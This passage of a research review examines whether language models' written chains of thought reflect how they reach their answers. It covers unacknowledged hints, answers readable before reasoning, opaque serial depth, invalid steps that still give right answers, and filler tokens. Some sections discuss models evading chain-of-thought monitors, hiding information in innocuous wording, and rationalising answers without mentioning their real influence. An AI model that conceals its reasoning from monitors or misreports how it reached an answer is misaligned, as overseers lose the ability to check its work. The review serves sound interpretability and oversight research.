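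Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This might help explain why the models that Richards and colleagues tested almost never mentioned the guesses they were given, all of which were correct. A model may be more likely to comment on a hint that conflicts with its own working than on one that agrees with it.

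Users often see only the final answer, where acknowledgements of hints are much rarer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of a long reasoning text anyway, so the omission may not be specific to hints.

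Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, report that irrelevant details can sway the answers of seven reasoning models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family, and that the written reasoning often omits them. For the Claude models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. All seven models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates may differ for today's leading systems.

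### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the assumption behind all these tests. They argue that any readable explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, since what it does report could be correct. They accept that hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, but deny that this measures faithfulness. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* had earlier argued, similarly, that people leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, and that nobody normally expects otherwise.

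To support their objection, Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to those explanations. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. When they made that model forget individual steps, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step whose loss changed the answer.

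These results suggest that steps can affect the answer even when they don't mention the hint, but they don't show that the explanations were faithful in the sense used here. The first test shows that a chain affected the answer, but a chain with a misleading premise can do that too. The second test is lenient, because a whole chain passes if just one step is influential.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations, while the other two small models had a chance below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or marked with black squares.

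They argue that the steady rise with more attempts fits incomplete reporting and does not fit a model that is faithful only at random. This part of the argument fails. If a model mentions the hint with probability p on each attempt, independently, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each explanation has probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it rises with k unless p is 0 or 1. With p = 0.13, it reaches 89% at 16 attempts. So a model that mentions the professor in about one explanation in eight would produce a result like Gemma's, regardless of why the other seven leave him out. The flat results for the other hints could mean that p was close to zero. A user normally reads only one explanation, and it is no more informative because another attempt would have mentioned the hint.

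Their best evidence comes from measuring the direct and indirect effects of a hint, as defined in the previous section. When a model saw the professor's hint but wrote reasoning that didn't mention it, that reasoning still made the hinted answer more likely after the hint was removed. This held for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For one model the indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the three sets, and for another it was smaller on two.

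When the metadata stated the answer, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect, which is consistent with the model taking the answer from the hint and then writing reasoning to support it. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the answer. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

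One weakness in this work is the language model used to detect whether an explanation mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions. They claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, not that all written reasoning is faithful.

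They are right about that, but "incomplete" does not describe every case in this section. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 describes carrying that the map does not show. In the cosine example, Claude presented a number it took from the user as if it had calculated it. To correct either account, Claude would have to withdraw the false part as well as mention the missing influence. "Incomplete" is the better word when the written steps are true and did produce the answer, and the model has left out only what led it to those steps.

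### How a hint can work through true statements

A hint can lead a model to a real solution. Suppose a pupil who is stuck on the pens problem sees £8 at the back of the book, realises that she has misread the price, and works the sum again correctly. She needed the book to find the solution, but her new working may still be how she gets her answer. If she didn't mention the book, her account would be incomplete, but the arithmetic would accurately record how she got from the price to the change.

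Macar and colleagues think that hints often work in a related way, by influencing many small choices as the model reasons. In the previous section's experiment with a professor's hint, the effect usually built up gradually instead of coming from one sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often. They call this nudged reasoning, and add in *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* that it can produce plausible text in which a search for logical holes is unlikely to find any. Unlike the pupil's working, such reasoning may lead to a wrong answer, as it did in this experiment.

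Macar and colleagues' study of job applications shows how this can matter even when no statement is false. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read a CV and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview for an IT job. The researchers changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They used eight CVs on which the model's decisions varied, and generated 500 chains of thought for each version. They then grouped similar sentences and estimated how each group affected the decision. For example, a remark that an earlier job had been more senior made rejection more likely.

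The candidate's name changed how often the model made certain remarks about a CV, which helps to explain differences in its decisions. All the remarks could be true, and the conclusion could follow reasonably from them, even though the name influenced which remarks the model included. Calling such an explanation merely incomplete would hardly satisfy a rejected candidate, who would need to know about the name's influence to challenge the decision.

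### Telling guidance from rationalisation

Suppose a user guesses that the change from £20 for four £3 pens is £8. The model writes "4 × £3 = £12; £20 − £12 = £8" and answers £8 without mentioning the guess. We cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used the guess to find the working, or took its answer from the guess and wrote the working only to justify it, but several experiments could help to decide.

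An experimenter could remove the guess, cut the working off at "£20 − £12 =" so that there is no £8 to copy, and let the model finish. If it answers £8, the steps are enough to produce the answer. But this doesn't show that the model used the steps when the guess was there, since either could have been enough on its own. The experimenter should also supply the guess with working that leads to a different answer, and see whether the model still answers £8. If it does, the guess can affect the answer even when the steps don't support it.

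Changing the £12 to £13 while leaving the guess in place would make the steps and the guess lead to different answers. An answer of £7 would mean that the model followed the steps, while £8 would suggest that it followed the guess, unless its continuation showed that it had corrected the £13.

These tests concern how the answer depends on the steps. An experimenter could test whether the guess shaped the steps by changing it to a wrong one, such as £9. A model that only uses guesses to look for a solution should find none that leads to £9, and should report this or answer £8. A model that works backwards would misread a price or use a false figure to reach £9, much as Claude did with the cosine. Richards and colleagues planted only correct guesses, so their 87 valid explanations could include both kinds of case. Repeating those questions with wrong guesses would help to separate them, and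 would not require access to the model's internals.

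## When the answer is settled early and when the steps are needed

A model that writes "4 × £3 = £12" as a step towards the answer £8 may already have worked out the £8. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the answer before the first step or partway through. They find it early on many questions, but on others it appears only as the model writes. There is also a theoretical reason why a model has to write out some calculations to complete them.

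### Reading an answer before the model writes it

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. For yes/no questions, researchers run the model on several hundred examples, record its activations just before the reasoning starts, and note which answer it eventually gives. The simplest probe subtracts the average of the activations that led to "no" from the average of those that led to "yes". This gives a direction, and the probe predicts "yes" for a new question if the model's activations point that way.

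*Post Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports results for five small models on four sets of questions. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | Probe's score before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from writing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
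| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where writing steps made little difference, and weakest on logical deduction. The models also seldom needed their steps. Replacing all the steps with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

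A model can have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still be influenced by the text. When the researchers swapped in a misleading chain of reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes performed best.

A probe may also detect something less definite than an answer. The researchers found that their probes' directions corresponded to general concepts, such as "impossible" in the anachronism task. An early impression that a statement is implausible predicts "no" well, but the model might still test that impression. Shifting the activations along these directions often flipped the answer. But the researchers kept shifting the activations while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that choice directly rather than an earlier decision.

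### Performative reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They call reasoning *performative* when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but goes on writing as if it were still working it out. To detect this, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain:

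- a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far
- *forced answering*, in which they cut the chain short and made the model answer at once
- a second language model, the *monitor*, which read the text and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and never fell below that. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the eventual answer hardly changed.

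On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where 0 means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its reasoning on the harder questions was less clearly genuine than DeepSeek-R1's.

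On the same MMLU questions, probes could decode the answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance. A model that knows more may therefore not need a chain of reasoning that another model needs.

One MMLU question shows why it would be risky to ignore the steps after a probe can read an answer. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted an answer that fits the older Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

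Such reversals seem to be uncommon on these questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. The model might still have used that text to check its answer, and would have changed the answer if it had found a problem, as in the Python case.

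On MMLU, remarks such as "wait" or "aha" made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in its other responses. Boppana and colleagues infer that these remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. That is plausible for a response as a whole, but they found no consistent link in time between individual remarks and changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that the model changed its mind where it wrote "wait".

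### How much comes after the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure step by step when models settle on an answer, using nine models and seven sets of reasoning questions. At the end of each step, they checked whether the activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. They calculated the probability with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final, word-choosing stage to activations from its earlier layers. The two checks gave the same result, both yes or both no, on 61.9% of steps on average.

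The 61.9% figure compares only when an answer becomes readable inside the model with when it appears in the model's text. It doesn't show that 61.9% of the steps were faithful, or that the rest had no effect. The measure also seems erratic. On one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, the match was 89.5% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 19.3% for the one with 14 billion and 89.7% for the one with 32 billion. There is no obvious reason for the middle-sized model alone to reason so differently, so some of the mismatch may come from how the method detects answers. The method would also count a model as having "reached" the answer in its text if it listed all the options at the start.

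Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, in which the model seems to keep writing after it has settled on an answer. They report that the answer never changed during these steps, but this is close to true by definition, because they defined the category as mismatched steps where the answer's probability barely moves.

The better evidence comes from altering the text. Replacing these steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, although part of that difference could arise if these steps tend to come late, when more of the reasoning is already in place. Much of this text seems to have been unnecessary for the answer.

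Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a general point after which steps stop mattering. They put an error into one step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer was then ahead of its nearest rival, which is its margin:

Effect of the error = 100 × (original margin − margin with the error) / |original margin|

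If the margin falls from 4 to 1, for example, the effect is 75. Ye and colleagues call the step where errors have the greatest average effect the *reasoning horizon*, leaving out the first step. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their results for individual models are more scattered:

| Task | Steps in the chain | Horizon for Llama | Horizon for DeepSeek | Horizon for Gemma |
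|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Nested brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

The figures don't justify a rule that readers can ignore the last 15–30% of a chain. Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%, and in two cases the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. Steps after a peak have smaller effects by definition, but not necessarily negligible ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could mean either that the model barely uses a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

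Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right, but errors in its steps *increased* the correct answer's margin, with an average effect of −52.5. Gemma apparently wasn't relying on the content of those steps on these puzzles.

Ye and colleagues also warn that a model may not use information that a probe can read. In the bracket task, a probe on Gemma's activations correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, yet Gemma never gave the right closing bracket. The warning is right, but this is a weak example of it. Gemma's steps included the number of open brackets in words, so the probe may have been picking up the number just written. That number also doesn't determine whether the next bracket should be round, square or curly.

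### Sums that models work out as they write

Most of the evidence for early answers comes from questions that a model can answer from memory or with little computation. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used small arithmetic problems with made-up variables, so a model could not simply remember the answers. One problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Following worked examples, the model copies out the equations, writes "B = 5", substitutes this into the first equation and finishes with "A = 6".

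They trained a separate probe for every position in the text and every layer of the model. All the values were single digits, so a blind guess would be right about one time in ten. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe got A right 17.9% of the time and B, which takes only one addition, 50.5%. During the written steps, probes could identify both values almost every time, first B and then A, typically a few tokens before each appeared in the text. The other eight models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

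Even when a simple probe scores low before the writing starts, the answer could already be there in a form the probe misses, so Kudo and colleagues also tested what caused the answer. They ran the model on another problem, copied its activations from one stretch of text into the run on the original problem, and checked whether the model now gave the other problem's answer. It often did when the activations came from the written steps, but copying those from the question had little effect. The answer depended most on the latest equations, such as "B = 5" when the model had just written it.

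This is good evidence that the models built up the answer through their steps, but it is limited to short sums in a fixed format, which the models solved almost perfectly. Kudo and colleagues also left open whether the model's state before writing influenced which steps it wrote. The chain records only the result of each addition, not how the model got from 2 + 3 to 5. The model may do that by some method of its own, as Claude did with 36 + 59.

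These results are consistent with those on logical deduction and GPQA-Diamond, where answers also tended to emerge during the reasoning. Li and colleagues' results complicate the simple rule that steps matter when a question is hard for the model and are for show when it is easy. Their timing measure tended to be worse where written steps improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), though this relationship depended heavily on one set of planning problems and was not significant under a different statistical test. A model may also need the first part of a chain to find the answer and then keep writing long after it has found it.

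### How much a model can do without writing

The limit on a transformer's unwritten computation, described in the introduction, suggests that a model will have to use its text to solve sufficiently hard problems. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument more precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Serial depth* is the number of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that must happen one after another. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. *Opaque* serial depth is the length of the longest such sequence between one point that people can read and the next.

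Their small example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each and puts out one number:

- **First layer:** each unit multiplies the input by a fixed number and then applies a simple function that turns negative results into zero. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
- **Second layer:** each unit multiplies its four inputs, all at once (1), adds the results (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4. Adding four numbers takes only two operations in sequence because the network can add two pairs simultaneously and then add the two totals.
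- **Output:** the network multiplies four numbers (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making the network wider adds little to the total. With eight units in each layer, each of the two additions would take three operations instead of two, and the total would be 11.

Suppose the original network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. It can then perform 27 operations in sequence. Its opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the two numbers passed between runs, but 27 if they can't.

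A language model that writes tokens is like the network with readable numbers in between. For a transformer with L layers, activations of width D and a text of T tokens, the opaque depth grows roughly in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this depth is at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B with the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length adds only 20. Writing more tokens lets the model do far more operations in sequence, but each result has to pass through a token before the next full run of the network can build on it.

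Suppose a problem needed 100,000 operations in sequence, with no shortcut. Gemma 3 27B would have to run at least nine times, so intermediate results would have to pass through at least eight written tokens. But eight tokens are only a few words, and reasoning models often write thousands, so this argument cannot show that a model needed all of them.

It also doesn't show which problems are hard enough to need written steps. The figure of 11,662 is an upper limit set by the design, and a trained model probably uses far less. The models in the arithmetic study worked out A only after they had started to write, although the problem needed just two additions. But a problem that looks long may have a shortcut, or the model may remember the answer from its training. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, have no shallow solution, but nobody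 knows the minimum depth needed to answer most questions people ask a chatbot.

### Designs that weaken the argument

The argument holds only if intermediate results have to pass through text. Some designs send activations back to the start of the network, so the model can continue a calculation without writing. Taking 1,000 steps this way would make the opaque depth about 1,000 times that of a single run.

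Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth has grown slowly in models with publicly available weights. By their count, none of these models that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They are less certain about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times deeper than the models just before it. They say it is unclear why its reasoning is harder to monitor, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the reason.

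The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts a block of text at once and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, for the same computation, its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot understand the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

### Clues that need working out

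If the necessity argument is right, written reasoning should be more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. Most of the hints in the previous section, such as a professor's opinion, gave the answer away, so a model could use them without mentioning them. A clue that the model has to work through should be harder to leave out of the written reasoning.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises an experiment published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models. The experiment used questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test because it also looked for instructions that would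 let a model use the clue without the monitor noticing, which the models struggled to do.

This is consistent with the low rates at which models acknowledge simple hints. A model may be able to use a professor's opinion without mentioning it, but it can't easily work through a complicated clue without writing down some of the steps. The monitor only had to detect that the model used a clue, so it could succeed even if many of the steps were superfluous or some of them misdescribed how the model used the clue.

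### Whether the words mean what they say

Even when part of the computation depends on the text, the model may not be using the words for their ordinary meaning. For example, a model could record whether an intermediate result was odd or even by writing "so" for odd and "therefore" for even in a valid paragraph about something else. The text would be necessary for the answer, but checking the argument would not show a reader what the model was using the text for.

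Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers could hide information in their text undetectably. But they expect models to use words mostly in the ordinary way, because models first learn language by predicting text that people wrote. A model that has learned to continue "4 × £3 =" as people do will have learned to treat "£12" as the price of the pens. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, which supports this expectation.

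Reinforcement learning weakens this reason, because it rewards steps for leading to right answers, whether or not people can understand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reinforcement learning has so far shaped written reasoning less than the initial training on human text, but that this could change if developers use much more of it. Measures of depth might not reflect the change. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count a chain as readable if the model first learned to imitate human text, even if later training has made the chain incomprehensible. This lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model, but a low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that the words still have their usual meaning.

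## Invalid reasoning that comes with right answers

In chain (d) of the pen example, the model writes "3 × 4 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8" and gets the right change, £8. The steps don't support the answer, but the model may still have used them. Models sometimes ignore their written steps and get the answer some other way, but they can also follow faulty steps and get the right answer by luck. Even text that contains no argument can help a model reach an answer.

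### Manatees in a salt marsh

To find out how often right answers come with invalid steps, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated problems that resemble school mathematics. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities the solution needs, so another program can check every step. One problem, slightly reworded, is:

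- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round after 22. With 18 ilea per manatee, there are 3 + 18 = 21 manatees in the marsh and 21 salivary glands in each. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 14 organs. The walruses are a distraction. The problem gives no rule for counting organs, so the solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its glands plus its ilea.

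The program accepts a chain if it passes four checks:

1. Every quantity that a step uses has an earlier definition.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The chain ends with the quantity in the question.

This is close to the introduction's definition of valid for the problem. A step that used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands would fail the second check, even though both are 21. The program doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a few chains pass with a wrong answer. One multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

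Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on problems that need up to 15 operations. Every training example had a valid chain with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training:

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
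| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At the hardest level, 750 right answers had invalid chains. In 366 of these, the program could find a fault from the chain alone, usually a line it could not parse. The other 384, just over half, failed only when the program compared them with the problem, so a reader who checked each line against the lines above it would have accepted them all. Training the model for twice as long reduced the share of invalid chains slightly, to 29%.

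The model's answers were still much more likely to be right when its chain was valid. At the hardest level, 94% of answers with valid chains were right, compared with 32% of those with invalid chains. Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments do not measure faithfulness, meaning whether a chain shows how the model got its answer, and that an invalid chain does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

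### How a right answer survives a wrong step

Nearly all of the 384 chains, 377 of them, used a wrong quantity in some step. The right answer survived in one of four ways:

| What happened to the error | Chains |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity, or the step's result, had the right value anyway | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer came out the same | 20 |
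| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In one chain, the model calculated 15 animals for Amboseli National Park when the right number was 6. The next quantity was 5 more than that number, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two, modulo 23. The difference is 5 either way, so the model still got the right answer, 22.

A model could have reached the right answer in such cases by following its own faulty steps. The study doesn't test whether it did, but these chains give little reason to suspect a hidden calculation. The two errors in the pen example looked suspicious because it would be quite a coincidence for them to cancel. Here the researchers searched thousands of chains and counted those with right answers, which selects for harmless errors. Errors that did change the answer are among the 1,611 invalid chains with wrong answers at the same level. Zeros also make a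 faulty step unusually likely to leave the answer right in iGSM, where a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

### Illogical shortcuts and silent corrections

Larger models also give right answers with bad arguments. Besides their reversed-question experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for *unfaithful illogical shortcuts*, which are clearly illogical steps that a model does not acknowledge as such. They tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They used problems with answers that are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with right answers. A language model picked out the steps each argument depended on and answered eight yes/no questions about each step. The researchers then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

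One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that, after "careful examination of the constraints", it had found no solutions for n = 2 or above.

The answer, n = 1 only, is right, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it, and Claude wrote nothing like a proof. For n of 3 or more, a proof could show that a, b and c must all be even. Halving them would give a smaller solution, which could be halved again without end, and that is impossible for positive whole numbers. The case n = 2 needs a similar argument about divisibility by 3.

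Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, to check whether the models had memorised the answers. They confirmed 14 of 17 suspected shortcuts there. When models retried problems where they had taken a shortcut, they took one again 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often than ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points.

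In separate conversations, the strongest models judged their own shortcuts to be illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors, but the models may have noticed them only when asked, as people often do with flaws in their own writing. Claude may have had better grounds for its answer that it left out, or it may have guessed from one failed case. If it guessed, the text describes its weak reasoning quite accurately, except for the "careful examination". Keeping only right answers would not have removed lucky guesses.

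Earlier versions of the paper also described *silent corrections*, in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so. The current version no longer includes them among its main findings. People make silent corrections too. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found one in a published set of handwritten examples, where the author changed −41 to −61 partway through a line and wrote (−61) × (−3) = 123. That product is 183, but (−41) × (−3) is 123. The author presumably multiplied the right numbers and miscopied one of them, so the line misreports a correct calculation.

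### Learning from bad examples

Schaeffer and colleagues found this error while preparing an experiment on *prompting*, in which a model sees a few worked examples before the question. They rewrote the examples for 23 difficult tasks with bad logic but right answers. One rewritten example includes the false step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. They tested one model, OpenAI's Codex. On average, it did best with valid examples, slightly worse with invalid ones, and worst with examples that gave only answers.

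The result concerns the steps in the examples, and the model's own steps may have been better. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) had already reported a similar result, and found that the steps models wrote after invalid examples looked much like those written after valid ones. Scores fell further when the example steps were irrelevant or out of order. The models may have learned from the examples how to set out an answer and then reasoned properly.

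Training on invalid reasoning can also lead to right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first trained a model with a billion parameters on eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers to school mathematics problems. The model solved 69.3% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 60.7% when the first stage used thousands of correct worked solutions and 35.0% with no first stage. Misra and colleagues conclude that the first stage mainly teaches the form of a solution. They don't show that the final model's steps were invalid, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to write correct ones.

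### Rows of dots

Dots contain no argument, so researchers can use them to test whether extra text helps a model regardless of its content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short digit strings, such as 01 and 73, and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, modulo 10. It failed when it had to answer immediately, but got every puzzle right when a row of dots came before the answer.

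The dots help because the model does some computation at every token, whatever the token is. At each dot, it can add one pair of strings in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third string that cancels the sum. It can then check all the dots for a match when it writes the answer. This works because the sums don't depend on one another. Dots cannot replace a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result, because they don't record that result in the text for the next step to use. The model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that listed the separate sums.

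Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots in 2023, but newer models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and 300 words of meaningless Latin worked just as well.

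*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the activations of two large open models. On small systems of equations, filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read intermediate results from the activations at the dots. Copying these activations from one problem into another changed 34.7% of the answers, though only 6.4% became the first problem's answer. The model was therefore using what it had computed at the dots, but a reader would not see that computation in the text.

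### Steps that belong to another problem

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged chains. For some models, they scrambled only the words and symbols at the start of each chain. Other models learned from *swapped* chains, which came from unrelated problems but ended with the right answer to the current one. None of these models wrote a valid chain.

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
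|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid chains | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped chains | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 10% scramble made no real difference to accuracy. Because it always scrambled whole sentences, it affected 21% of the text, but the names and numbers were still there and the later sentences still made sense. These chains fail the check because part of each one is unreadable, but they still contain most of the working.

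The swapped chains are much stranger. In one problem, each bass has 11 of a certain bone, and each shark has as many of another bone as a bass has of the first. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all with the result 0, and then correctly answered 11. It must have got the 11 from the question. The model trained only on answers did better than the swapped model's average of 81.7%, so that average doesn't show that irrelevant steps help. It is high mainly because most test problems were short. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model was right only 20% of the time.

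Swapped steps did much better in an earlier experiment with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid after writing a log of a search by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 3 steps from the start, 4 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A program can replay the log and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

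| Training text | Right paths | Right paths with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second type of maze, which had loops and open spaces, the model trained on swapped logs found 89.1% of paths, while the model trained on correct logs found 56.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-log model's score to 89.1%, but the share of its right paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the original type of maze, reinforcement learning improved accuracy and left validity near 98%. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't reliably make the steps more valid, although Samineni and colleagues found that it made the steps of a small mathematics model more coherent.

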